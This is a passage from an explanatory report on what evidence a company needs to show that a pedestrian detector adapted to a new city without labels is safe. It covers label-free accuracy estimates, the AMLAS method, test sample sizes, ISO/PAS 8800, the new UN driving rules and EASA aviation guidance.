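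Rosenfeld and Garg predicted that failure mathematically. A critic with a discrepancy (D_target − D_source) of 0.1 can also serve as a discriminator that identifies the domain correctly 55% of the time. If adversarial training ensures that no such discriminator can do better than 55%, then no such critic can have a discrepancy above 0.1, whatever the true error. Training can therefore lower the limit without necessarily lowering the true error. The limit computed from features still held, but it exceeded the true error by 19 points on average. A model that was wrong 3% of the time might get a limit of 22%, which would be correct but of little use to the company.

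These results are less informative about driving, where self-training dominates. The paper groups FixMatch with the source-only models, so the averages do not show whether self-training on its own made the estimates worse.

Measures that need no target labels can improve while target accuracy falls. Chen and colleagues trained models directly for a high InfoMax score. As they gave this goal more weight, the score rose and target accuracy fell steeply. When they trained CDAN to transfer from synthetic to real images, target accuracy was close to its peak after the first pass through the data and then declined, even though the features of the two domains became better aligned and source accuracy held up. They propose checking whether a prediction stays the same when the image is altered, because predictions for wrongly aligned images proved less stable. This may work less well for methods such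 as MIC, which train the student model to give the same answer for altered images.

Importance weighting can also miss errors in the target domain. In Zhao and colleagues' example, alignment matched the features of the two domains exactly, but with the labels reversed. Every weight would then be 1, so DEV's estimate would equal the source error. That estimate would be zero for a classifier that is always right in the source and always wrong in the target.

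### A second opinion from a foundation model

One response is to use a second model that has not been adapted. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, used CLIP and SigLIP, two foundation models trained on images with captions. Their method rescales the foundation model's confidence to match the tested model's, then averages the two predictions, giving more weight to the more confident one. It uses this average in place of the missing label and measures how well the tested model agrees with it. It then converts the agreement into an estimated error rate using a threshold set on labelled source data, much as ATC does.

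With CLIP, the estimates differed from the true error by an average of 6.5 points over 18 test sets, the best result in the comparison. The average difference was 7.3 points with SigLIP and 6.7 with the best older method, which uses only the tested model's outputs. Using a large outside model therefore improved the average by at most 0.2 points. This method gave the most accurate estimates on six of the 18 sets.

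The second opinion also depends partly on the tested model. If the tested model has a confidence of 0.95 and CLIP 0.60, the tested model contributes 61% of the average it is then compared with. Adaptation that raised the tested model's confidence would raise that share. Li and colleagues tested models trained on source data, so their results do not show how large this effect would be.

Their experiments, like the other image experiments described here, concern classification, where every image receives a prediction. In detection, a missed pedestrian might have no confidence score for ATC to count, and in segmentation, most of the pixels ATC counted would be road and sky.

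### What the estimates are good for

Defenders of label-free estimates can point to a good record. Where agreement follows a line, the estimates are often off by one or two points, and checking for the line requires no labels. The disagreement limit almost never failed for models without adversarial training. The impossibility results describe what could happen in some conceivable city, but real cities are rarely that unfavourable. An estimate can also cover every hour of video the company has recorded, whereas a labelled test set covers only the images that somebody had time to label.

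This is a sound argument for using the estimates, even rough ones, as an alarm. If the share of unconfident predictions doubles in fog, or if models that used to agree start to disagree, the company has good reason to delay the launch and label the foggy images first.

The absence of an alarm is much weaker evidence. Rosenfeld and Garg found that the usual estimators tend to overstate accuracy, most of all when the true accuracy is low. The errors in these estimates are also large compared with the differences that matter on the road. A detector that misses one pedestrian in twenty scores only 4.9 points lower than one that misses one in a thousand, while the best method in Li and colleagues' comparison was off by 6.5 points on average. Estimates may be closer for models that make few mistakes.

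The company could add a safety margin, chosen by testing the estimator in cities where it has labels. Rosenfeld and Garg tried something similar with the older estimators. They used all but one dataset to adjust the estimates so that they covered the true error at a chosen rate, then tested them on the remaining dataset. There, the adjusted estimates covered the true error at a rate fairly close to the chosen one, but below it, and they were less accurate than the disagreement limit.

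## What must a safety argument show about the target domain?

Label-free estimates are often wrong by several percentage points. Whether that matters in city B depends on how often the detector is allowed to miss a pedestrian, and no benchmark provides that limit. The company has to start from the accident it wants to prevent and work out from there what it needs to know about the detector.

### From a hazard to a limit on missed pedestrians

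Researchers at the University of York developed a method for this called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages: scope, requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. At each stage, engineers collect evidence and write part of an argument. Together the parts form an assurance case about safety, called a safety case.

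Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, work through the example of a car that must obey stop signs. If it misses one, it may drive into a junction and hit another vehicle. The engineers decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver. They divide this by the number of signs the car passes in that distance to get the acceptable chance of missing any one sign. The car's top speed and worst braking performance determine how far away it must see the sign. The detector must therefore find a stop sign within 80 metres in 95% of video frames. It must also have a false-detection rate below 1% per frame and locate the sign to within 1.2 metres of its true position.

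For city B, the hazard is that the car hits a pedestrian because it did not brake in time. Suppose the brakes take one second to respond and then slow the car by 5 metres per second every second. At 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) the stopping distance is

13.9 + 13.9² / (2 × 5) ≈ 33 metres

At 30 km/h it is only 15 metres. Suppose also that the car as a whole may miss at most one in 10,000 pedestrians in its path. Because a lidar system also detects pedestrians, the engineers allow the camera's detector to miss at most one in 100. The detector must then recognise at least 99 of every 100 pedestrians before the car is within 33 metres of them.

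The requirement must also state the conditions in which it applies. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, derived such conditions for a self-parking car using a fault tree, a diagram of the events that could combine to cause an accident. They linked those events to things the car can measure, such as light, rain, fog and its own speed, and divided each measurement into numerical bands. The densest fog band, for example, covers visibility below 60 metres.

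To complete the argument, the company needs a measured miss rate with an allowance for chance, and reasons to believe that the pedestrians in the test represent those the car will meet in city B. This is a lot of work even for a simple system. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency braking system in a simulator in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. They deliberately kept the operational design domain minimal, and the safety case still needed 34 pieces of evidence.

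### Where adaptation enters the argument

Hawkins and colleagues require three separate sets of data. Developers train and tune models on the development data, then use the internal test data to choose among them. Nobody runs a model on the verification data until the developers consider it fit for release. These sets correspond to the three uses of target labels: training models, choosing among them and measuring the performance of the chosen one. Unsupervised adaptation replaces the labels only in the first set.

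Pseudo-labels complicate the safety argument even during development, because AMLAS includes requirements on the accuracy of labels in the development data. The company cannot show how accurate its pseudo-labels are without checking some of them against correct labels.

Verification has to be independent of development. Hawkins and colleagues explain that developers who know which images a model fails on can produce a version that passes on those images but still has the underlying fault. They recommend more independence for more critical models, for example by using data from other hospitals or having a separate team or organisation do the testing.

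Borg and colleagues require that verification data must not have influenced training in any way. This rule also applies to unlabelled images used for adaptation, because they influence the model too. If the company adapts its detector to all its video from city B and later labels some of that video as a test set, the detector has already trained on the test images. The company therefore has to set aside entire drives before adaptation begins.

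Benchmark results belong to the learning stage, where engineers justify their choice of method. Paterson and colleagues choose a well-known detector, YOLO, partly because others have used it successfully for driving. The company could cite the gains of VFM-UDA++ on Cityscapes in the same way, but those gains cannot replace a measurement in city B. Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Harmonized Approach*, distinguish a risk argument, which explains how the makers reduced the danger, from a confidence argument, which gives reasons to trust the risk argument. They adopt the rule that everything in a risk argument must have a direct role in the chain of causes leading to the hazard. Under this rule, the risk argument can include missed pedestrians in city B but not a Cityscapes score.

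AMLAS requires data relevant to the place of use and an explanation of any gap between the data and that place, but it does not explicitly require labelled data from city B. In the stop-sign example, the images come from Germany although the car will drive in the UK, so the engineers remove images of signs that British roads do not have. The company could likewise offer test results from city A if it could show that the differences between the cities do not affect the detector.

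That is harder for pedestrians. Road signs have official designs that engineers can look up, but there is no list of the ways people in city B dress, carry loads or step out between parked cars. The claim that none of these differences matters is a claim about the detector's errors in city B, and the company has no labels to check it against.

Simulated images can fill some gaps, and AMLAS permits them where real ones would be too dangerous or expensive to collect. Developers must then show that the differences between the simulator and the road do not matter. Borg and colleagues found that synthetic data particularly limited the validity of their negative examples, which are scenes where the system should not detect a pedestrian.

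### What an average can hide

Suppose adaptation improves 18 of the 19 Cityscapes classes by 9 points each and makes pedestrians 10 points worse. The change in mIoU is

(18 × 9 − 10) / 19 = 152 / 19 = 8 points

A paper could report this as a large success even though the model got worse at the one thing the company's safety argument is about.

Published results for a strong method are less alarming. When Wei and colleagues adapted the smaller DINOv2 model, the pedestrian score also improved, though by less than the average. The conflict is clearer in the scores that Hoyer and colleagues collected for older methods, where DACS has a higher mIoU than CBST but scores 8.8 points lower on bicycles. A company choosing between the two by mIoU would have picked the one that was worse on bicycles. Because both are adaptation methods, this comparison does not show that adaptation itself lowered the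 bicycle score.

Hawkins and colleagues warn that a system can meet its target on a single measure and still behave in unintended ways. The later stop-sign example from Paterson and colleagues carries this risk because it translates three requirements into one, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. They add that engineers must show this threshold is sufficient. A detector that finds 90% of the signs and never raises a false alarm would reach 0.90 but miss twice as many signs as the original requirement allows.

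An average over people can hide a similar problem. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of an automatic train that is allowed to miss at most one person in 100 million. It misses one in 10 billion people with light skin and one in 50 million with dark skin. If the groups are equally large, the average is about one in 100 million, so the train appears to meet its target while people with dark skin face twice the permitted risk. Wiesbrock proposes proving that the train meets the limit for each group separately. The company should do the same for night, rain and other conditions in which the detector may do worse.

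The mix of test cases also affects the average. Wiesbrock imagines a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Testing it on 900 cats and 100 dogs gives 94% accuracy, while testing it on 100 cats and 900 dogs gives 86%. With the proportions of cats and dogs found in Germany, the figure would be 90.7%.

Wiesbrock wants test cases in proportion to how often they occur, whereas Paterson and colleagues want verification data to contain additional difficult cases. The company can do both if it records the conditions in each test image and weights the results by how common those conditions are in city B. Its unlabelled video shows how often the streets are dark or wet, but the company still needs labelled images to measure the miss rate in each condition.

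### How many pedestrians a test needs

If the detector misses a share p of pedestrians, its chance of finding all n pedestrians in a test is (1 − p)^n, provided that the trials are independent. A perfect result is therefore evidence against a high miss rate. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

After n trials without a miss, the company can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 3/n. This approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. To support a limit of 1%, the system must detect 299 pedestrians without a miss, and to support 0.1%, it must detect 2,995.

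These are the smallest possible tests, and a good detector will often fail them. One that misses 0.5% of pedestrians, half the permitted rate, has a 22% chance of finding all 299. If the company plans a test that allows one miss, it needs 473 pedestrians.

Wiesbrock gives a formula for a test that a good detector will usually pass. Suppose the company wants a detector with a 0.5% miss rate to pass 95% of the time and one with a 1% miss rate to pass only 5% of the time. The test then needs about 3,130 pedestrians and can allow up to about 22 misses.

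If the limit applies separately to each condition, each condition needs its own test. Paterson and colleagues list six features that could affect the recognition of a stop sign, including rain, fog and glare, with three or four levels each. That makes 1,728 combinations, so testing 299 signs in each would require more than half a million signs. Hawkins and colleagues accept that complete coverage is impossible for most practical systems, but require engineers to identify the gaps and explain why those gaps are acceptable.

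### Frames, drives and cities as samples

Video can reach these numbers quickly while showing only a few different people. At 30 frames per second, ten seconds of video contain 300 frames. If each pedestrian stays in view for two seconds, those frames may show only five people, each in 60 nearly identical images. A detector that misses someone in one frame will probably miss them in the next.

A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much information the repeated frames add:

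effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of frames, m is the number of frames per person and ρ is the correlation between the results for frames of the same person. For example, 3,000 frames showing 50 people, with 60 frames each and a correlation of 0.9, have an effective sample size of about 55. If the detector made no mistakes on these frames, treating them as independent would put the upper limit on its miss rate at 0.1%, but the effective sample size puts it at about 5%.

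Different people filmed on one drive are not fully independent samples either. They share conditions such as rain, low sun or a dirty lens, so 300 pedestrians from one drive are weaker evidence than 300 from many drives.

Dependence between frames affects the requirement as well as the test. If a detector finds stop signs in 95% of frames and its misses are independent, the chance that it misses a sign ten times in a row is about one in 10 trillion. But suppose branches partly cover one sign in 20, and the detector misses that sign in every frame and finds all the others. It still scores 95% over all frames, but the car drives past one stop sign in 20 without stopping. The company should therefore count people rather than frames, and record whether the detector found each person early enough for the car to stop.

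The same reasoning limits what a score on Cityscapes can support. The 500 validation images come from three cities: Frankfurt, Lindau and Münster, as the file names show. They may be enough to estimate how well a model labels similar images from those cities, but for a claim about a new city the sample size is three. Suppose the three were a random sample of cities and an adapted detector was good enough in all of them. If p is the share of all cities where the detector fails, setting (1 − p)^3 to 0.05 gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 63% for p, so the detector could still fail in more than half of all cities. If it passed in ten cities, the limit would still be 26%.

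This calculation uses only whether the detector passed in each city. A company whose detector passed easily in all three cities could argue for a lower limit by assuming that results vary little between cities, but three cities are too few to check that assumption. They are also not a random sample, since all three are in Germany and the Cityscapes team avoided recording in heavy rain or snow.

The term "validation set" can also mislead safety engineers. The University of York's *2.3 Implementing requirements using ML* explains that validation in machine learning is the development team's tuning of a model during training, whereas in software engineering it is an independent assessment. Adaptation researchers have used the Cityscapes validation images to compare and improve their methods for years, so a score on them would not meet the AMLAS standard of independence.

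### Evidence about a model that has changed

Adaptation changes the detector's parameters, so the detector the company installs in city B is not the one it tested in city A. Paterson and colleagues repeat their deployment checks whenever engineers update a component. In their example, the engineers convert a finished model to a lighter software library that stores its parameters less precisely. They rerun the verification tests because of that conversion alone, and thousands of steps of self-training can change a model far more.

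The hazard is the same in city B, and the company can keep its requirements and test procedure where roads and speeds are similar, but it must measure the miss rate again. If the adapted detector will also replace the old one in city A, the company should retest it there, which takes little extra work because it already has the labels. Running both detectors on the same images would reveal any pedestrians that only the old one finds. The company can hope for few such losses, because the models that Englert and colleagues adapted to Cityscapes also did better on other streets, but those results were averaged over classes and could hide a loss on pedestrians.

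Test-time adaptation makes this harder because the model keeps changing after the test. The company could freeze each new version and test it before release, but the model would no longer adapt on the road. Or it could test the adaptation procedure on many complete labelled drives, including sudden changes such as leaving a dark tunnel. Each drive would count as roughly one trial, because errors early in a drive can affect the model for the rest of it.

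Evidence can also become outdated even if the model stays the same, for example when city B replaces its street lighting or electric scooters become popular. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires manufacturers to monitor and update the safety argument after the vehicles enter service.

### How far the rest of the car can compensate

A carmaker might object that the camera's detector doesn't need to be nearly perfect, because what matters is whether the car hits someone. Paterson and colleagues agree that safety depends on the whole system, and Hawkins and colleagues allow engineers to set a looser requirement where other components provide a backup. Without a backup, the camera's detector would have to meet the limit of one miss in 10,000 by itself, and a test with no misses would need about 30,000 pedestrians. With lidar as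 a backup, the company set the limit at one in 100, which needs only 299.

This works only if the two systems rarely miss the same people. If each misses one pedestrian in 100 independently, both miss one in 10,000. Now suppose that one encounter in 100 is especially difficult, such as a person half hidden behind a parked van in heavy rain. Each system misses half of the people in these encounters and 0.5% of the rest. Each still misses about one pedestrian in 100 overall, but the two together miss

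0.01 × 0.5² + 0.99 × 0.005² ≈ 0.0025

That is one in 400, or 25 times the permitted rate. To find out which case applies in city B, the company has to know where the pedestrians were when both systems missed them.

The backup that Hawkins and colleagues have in mind also avoids machine learning. A lidar detector trained to recognise people may lose accuracy in a new city too, as lidar car detectors did when moved from Germany to the USA. A simple rule that brakes for any solid object in the car's path would depend less on what people in city B look like, though it would stop the car for some harmless objects.

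Driving more slowly reduces the burden more reliably. At 30 km/h the detector must detect a pedestrian by the time they are 15 metres away, instead of 33, and a person at 15 metres looks more than twice as tall in the image as one at 33. The company could begin at low speed in city B and raise the limit as evidence accumulates.

The car can also monitor its surroundings and slow down when the detector is likely to struggle. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance feed measurements of conditions such as light and fog into a statistical model that continually updates an estimate of the detector's reliability. Such a monitor can respond to fog, which the car measures, but it would give no warning if the detector missed people carrying large loads on a clear day. Before relying on it, the company would have to test how often the monitor reacts when the detector fails in city B, which requires labelled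 examples of those failures.

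## What do road-vehicle standards and regulators accept as evidence?

The company also has to convince outsiders that the car is safe in city B. These may include independent assessors and, in many countries, a government authority that approves vehicles before sale. They work from regulations, which are binding, and standards, which are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. For automated driving, the main regulations and standards call for a documented safety argument and leave much of the choice of evidence to the manufacturer.

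### The voluntary standards

ISO 26262 covers accidents caused by malfunctions, such as a camera that stops working. ISO 21448 covers accidents caused by functional insufficiencies, where every part works as designed but the system still does something unsafe. If the detector misses pedestrians in city B because they look different from those in its training data, nothing has malfunctioned, so the problem falls under ISO 21448.

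ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually called ISO/PAS 8800, extends both standards to systems that use AI. It offers principles for building an assurance argument for each project. Its introduction explains that it does not set detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk because AI has too many uses in cars and changes too quickly. The company therefore cannot look up how many pedestrians its test needs and has to justify a number itself.

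ISO/TS 5083 covers automated driving systems, and one of its annexes applies ISO/PAS 8800 to them. UL 4600, an American standard, covers safety cases for autonomous products. Both are voluntary too.

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a guide for the British Standards Institution, restates the main requirements of the ISO/PAS 8800 chapters on data and on verification and validation. Manufacturers must analyse how shortcomings in their data could lead the system to violate a safety requirement. They must then set data requirements that prevent or reduce those shortcomings, and trace each data requirement back to a safety requirement.

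Each test case must have pass/fail criteria, and the tests must "adequately verify" the safety requirements within the system's specified input space, the range of inputs it has to handle. Adding city B extends that range. The company could still argue that its tests from city A are adequate, since the wording does not require test images to come from any particular place.

The demand for pass/fail criteria is harder to meet without target labels. Engineers can write some criteria that don't need labels. For example, they could darken an image and require the detector to draw the same boxes as before. But a detector that misses a pedestrian in both versions would pass this test.

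### The evidence in a worked example

Hawkins applies these requirements to the stop-sign detector for UK roads that Paterson and colleagues also describe. The roughly 52,000 German images show 43 classes of sign. The table lists the five data requirements and the evidence the engineers offer for each.

| Data requirement | Evidence in the example |
|---|---|
| Images represent those from the car's own camera | The camera was a different one, but its performance was comparable and its resolution identical |
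| All signs are ones found on UK roads | Engineers removed images of irrelevant German signs |
| Each box encloses the whole sign, including hidden parts | Trained staff drew the boxes, and engineers checked a random sample |
| Every sign has an equal number of samples | Engineers merged rare wildlife warnings into one class and left out some speed limits |
| Samples cover each viable combination of conditions | Heavy rain was too rare, so engineers added synthetic images |

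City B's unlabelled video would meet the first requirement better than the German images do, because the company's own cameras recorded it on the streets where the car will drive. Adaptation therefore has an advantage over training only on data from elsewhere.

The requirement for accurate boxes would also apply to pseudo-labels. If the company had staff check a random sample, as in the example, the sample should include images in which the teacher detected no people.

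The last requirement shows why engineers turn to synthetic data. Collecting one image of each of the 43 sign classes in each of the 1,728 combinations of conditions would take 74,304 images, but only 52,000 are available. Some combinations are not viable, but the total allows for only one image of each class per combination.

The engineers used simple mathematical models to add fog and generative AI to add rain and glare, then checked a random sample of the AI-generated images. They also altered images in the verification set where they could not obtain real ones, so the guide accepts some synthetic data even in the final test. Adding fog to a labelled photograph does not move the sign, so the original label remains valid. Altering photographs from city A like this could show how well the detector performs in worse weather, but the photographs would still not include the people of city B.

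The fog test also shows how hard such results can be to interpret. It was meant to show that the detector finds stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. The detector kept its mean average precision at 0.9 or above until the artificial haze reached a level of 0.5. To support the intended claim, an engineer would also need to know what density of real fog corresponds to 0.5 and how well people see signs through it. Hawkins mentions that the system could instead be required to work only up to a certain level of fog. The company could likewise exclude heavy snow from its operational design domain in city B until it has evidence that its system works in snow.

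People outside the development team created the verification data, but Hawkins does not say where the images were taken. If they also came from Germany, the example supports a claim about British roads without using any British labels, and the company could cite it as a precedent for relying on tests from city A. It would be a weak precedent for pedestrians, because there is no official list of them to check against, as there is for road signs.

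The example also includes a form of transfer between settings. The engineers began training with a network from an autonomous truck because they judged that the two vehicles encounter similar enough scenes. They recorded this choice and their reasons, but the finished model still had to pass the same tests. A company could probably include adaptation in a safety case in the same way, by justifying it as a training method and then testing the resulting model.

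Choosing the model is harder to do without labels. The engineers trained many candidates, used the internal test data to find those that met the requirements, and chose the one among them with the best trade-off between missed signs and false alarms. Without target labels, the company would have to use a validator, and the guide does not say whether that would be acceptable.

The guide is an illustration and does not address every requirement in ISO/PAS 8800. An authority would not have to accept a safety case just because it followed the guide's steps.

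### What the standards' silence on adaptation means

Hawkins's example mentions neither domain adaptation nor label-free accuracy estimates, and neither term appears in the headings of ISO/PAS 8800. An August 2024 draft has a more detailed list of contents, which includes "Distributional shift and its mitigation", "Hyperparameter tuning" and "Transfer learning". The text under such headings could discuss adaptation, but those headings belong to an informative annex, which offers guidance and sets no requirements.

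The term's absence from the headings is not surprising, because ISO states that the document does not focus on the details of specific AI methods. Neither the company nor an assessor can therefore cite the headings as official acceptance of adaptation in place of a labelled test, or as a ban on adapted models.

The standard requires manufacturers to identify and evaluate differences between the development environment and the "target execution environment". The latter seems to refer to the computer in the car, because the draft's headings on the subject include optimising a model's parameters and distilling a large model into a smaller one. Adaptation researchers could misread the requirement as a rule about moving a model from one city to another.

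The document's chapter on safety during operation is more relevant to city B, because it puts "AI re-training, re-validation, re-approval and re-deployment" under a single heading. Adapting the detector to city B is a kind of retraining, so the company should expect an assessor to ask how it validated the new version.

Engineers trying to apply the standard also treat training and testing separately. In *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025) present a framework from the chip company Qualcomm that follows ISO/PAS 8800. They mention domain adaptation among research techniques for narrowing the gap between simulated and real data, alongside automatic labelling to enlarge training sets. They describe test sets as a way to rigorously evaluate a model across different scenarios or operational design domains. They also turn general data properties into measurable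 requirements, because they consider the existing standards too high-level to do so alone. The framework is one company's interpretation and has no official force.

### The new United Nations rules

The broadest binding rules for automated driving have not yet taken effect. In June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle regulation voted for common rules. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that they apply to Levels 3, 4 and 5 of driving automation. At Level 3 a person must be ready to take over, and at Level 5 the car can drive itself anywhere a person could.

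The forum adopted identical rules under two treaties, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Countries in the 1958 treaty accept each other's approvals, so a manufacturer approved in one country can sell the same vehicle in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China are outside that treaty and voted for the rules under a 1998 treaty, which does not provide for mutual recognition.

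The version under the 1958 treaty, UN Regulation No. 185, was still a draft in late 2026. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the treaty's members six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of the 62 members, meaning at least 13, object. A country can accept the regulation but choose not to apply it from that date.

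Under the new rules, an automated system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must demonstrate this through simulation, track testing and real-world trials. According to the summary of the proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), manufacturers also need an audited safety management system and a safety case showing that the automated system can handle the whole driving task.

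Before the vote, Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) noted that the draft 1998 version relied on this kind of safety assurance instead of explicit performance metrics. If approvals follow that approach, the company will have to derive its own limit on missed pedestrians and defend it to the authority. The accounts by Sidley and GlobalAutoRegs mention neither domain adaptation nor label-free estimates.

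Real-world trials would give the company some evidence from the target domain even if nobody labelled an image. When a safety driver brakes for a pedestrian the car has missed, the intervention marks an error, much as a label would. But safety drivers intervene only when a situation looks dangerous. If the detector misses ten people standing safely on the pavement and one stepping into the road, the record may contain only one intervention, which is not enough to estimate the miss rate.

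Countries are still discussing how authorities should assess the evidence. In a September 2026 paper, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom pointed out that Regulation 185 has no provisions for assessing some of its requirements. The European Commission listed generating evidence and testing whether a safety case is suitable among the matters that need more work. A guidance document will explain the rules and give examples, but it adds no new obligations, according to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of a draft. A separate UN group on AI plans to submit a reference document in June 2027.

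In October 2026 the Netherlands made a proposal, still only a proposal, that could directly affect adapted models. Manufacturers would operate an "AI management system" covering data, model development, testing, changes and monitoring. Authorities would regulate the manufacturer's processes, so they would not need special test procedures for AI or have to approve every model update again. This would be practical, since manufacturers may update models often. The company might then be able to adapt its detector to city B under its own approved process. Authorities would no longer see each new model, so a labelled test might happen only if that process required one.

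### National and regional rules

European Union Regulation 2022/1426 sets binding type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles. In the United States, individual states can require permits. To deploy driverless cars in California, for example, a company needs a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles and has to describe the operational design domain in its application.

American federal guidance on automated driving is voluntary. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, began updating it in July 2026 and plans to take comments until July 2027. GlobalAutoRegs lists safety cases, driverless deployment, and verification with advanced testing methods among the possible chapters. These chapters could cover adapted models or label-free estimates, but neither is listed so far.

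### When simulation counts as evidence

Regulators already accept simulation as a substitute for some data from the road. Under the new UN rules, it can form part of the evidence, provided the virtual tools meet what WAM calls strict credibility criteria. The EU regulation has its own criteria, including how accurately the simulation reproduces real data and whether it suits the vehicle's operational design domain.

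Suppose the company stages 20 encounters with a dummy pedestrian on a test track and recreates each one in its simulator. The detector finds the dummy from farther away in the simulator than on the track, by 3 metres on average and never by more than 6. At 50 km/h, it has to find a pedestrian at least 33 metres away. If it finds a simulated pedestrian at 45 metres, it passes even after allowing for a 6-metre error, because the real distance would be 39 metres. If it finds one at 36 metres, the real distance could be only 30, so an assessor should ask for a physical test.

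The comparison makes the simulator credible only for conditions similar to those on the track. Twenty encounters with one dummy in daylight provide little evidence of the simulator's accuracy for people carrying umbrellas at night. The example also treats the largest error in 20 trials as the largest possible, so a careful assessor would want a wider margin.

Regulators may soon accept simulation in more areas. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the UN is discussing virtual testing as an optional alternative to physical tests in other vehicle regulations. One proposal, from the United Kingdom and the European Commission, builds on Regulation 185. OICA, the international association of carmakers, has suggested a different, multi-layered approach. Regulators' willingness to replace some physical tests helps the case for other substitutes, if their developers can show comparable evidence of accuracy.

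Adaptation produces a model, not a measurement of that model, so it is not such a substitute. A label-free accuracy estimate is closer to one. If the company set a safety margin by testing its estimator in cities where it has labels, an assessor could examine those tests much as they would examine a comparison of simulator and track results.

The estimate would have to be very accurate to be useful. In the example, a simulator error of 6 metres is acceptable because the first result passed by 12 metres. The detector is allowed to miss at most one pedestrian in 100, so an estimator that is sometimes wrong by 2 percentage points could not confirm that the detector meets the limit, even if the estimated miss rate were zero. The best estimates in Li and colleagues' comparison were off by more than 2 percentage points on average.

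The company could also build a simulated version of city B, in which every pedestrian would have a label. To establish the simulator's credibility, engineers would compare the detector's results on simulated scenes with its results on matching real ones. They would need target labels for at least some of the real scenes to know where the people were. If those scenes covered the main conditions in city B, the simulator could extend the evidence to rarer ones. Both treaty versions of the UN rules combine simulation with physical testing, which fits using simulation to supplement target labels better than using it to replace them completely.

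### How developers collect evidence after launch

Large developers describe a continuous cycle of collecting data and correcting their models, which Abbaspour and colleagues call a data flywheel. The system flags likely mistakes in data from vehicles on the road and returns them to the annotation system for new labels. Engineers then retrain the model. This process uses target labels, but it directs most of the labelling effort to cases where something appears to have gone wrong.

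Tesla and Waymo both use such a cycle, according to Abbaspour and colleagues. Tesla's system had taken in more than 9 billion miles of supervised driving by early 2026. Waymo's Critic model automatically picks out poor driving from over 100 million autonomous miles and sends those cases to a simulator for further training. These are descriptions of the companies' own systems, and the mileage totals do not show how either company decides that a car is ready for a new city.

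A flywheel can improve a model well but is a poor way to measure its miss rate. Suppose the detector misses 100 pedestrians in city B and the system flags 40 of them. Annotators can label all 40 and engineers can correct the model, but nobody knows about the other 60. To estimate the total number of misses, annotators also need to label a random sample of the images the system did not flag.

The new UN rules require manufacturers to keep monitoring performance after launch. The European Commission has been studying safety performance indicators for this purpose, including events such as near misses that can reveal danger before anyone is hurt. Researchers tested two indicators on a dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance headway, the gap to the road user ahead, separated crashes from normal driving with an area under the curve of 0.883, meaning that a randomly chosen crash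 would score higher for danger than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Time to collision, which also accounts for speed, had an area under the curve of 0.832.

Such indicators need no image labels, but the car has to locate the other road user. If both the camera and the lidar miss a pedestrian, the car has no distance to record and may log an uneventful drive. The indicators also can't reveal a problem in city B until the car has started driving there. The company could start by collecting them at low speed with a safety driver on board, while annotators label a random sample of the recorded video.

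## What do aviation, medical-device and general AI rules accept?

Road-vehicle regulators let carmakers choose most of their own evidence, but European aviation guidance is more specific about test data. This is partly because older aviation standards don't suit machine learning well. Those standards assume that engineers build a system from requirements, whereas a trained model gets much of its behaviour from data, as *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains.

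### What European aviation guidance asks of test data

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper covers systems that assist people or act under their supervision. It is non-binding guidance that sets objectives and offers possible ways to meet them.

As in AMLAS, EASA wants three separate data sets, one for training models, one for choosing among them and one for verifying the finished model. Each set has to be complete and representative of the operational design domain. If developers change the model after a poor test result, they may need a new test set, because the old one has influenced the design. EASA may accept some overlap between the sets for less critical systems.

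Under EASA's guidance, test data should ideally be real. Synthetic data can complement them where real data are hard to obtain, for example at the limits of what an aircraft can safely do. As an exception, EASA allows a model that imitates a detailed physics simulation to be tested entirely on data from that simulation. This exception does not cover a camera system that has to recognise real runways.

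### Approval at a second airport

EASA considers a case very similar to the move to city B, in which a system approved at one airport needs approval at another. Suppose a manufacturer has a camera system that finds the runway at airport A, and has recorded unlabelled video of many approaches to airport B. The manufacturer can reuse its data quality requirements, choice of network and training requirements. But it has to collect and label data on the ways airport B differs, divide the data into sets and test the model's performance again.

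The manufacturer might reply that airport B does not differ in any way that matters, so the existing data already cover it. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, offer a method that could support part of this argument. They treat each recorded set of conditions, such as an altitude and a visibility, as an anchor point. A new set of conditions x gets a score αᵢ(x) for its closeness to each anchor, from 0 to 1, and the scores combine as

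α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × …

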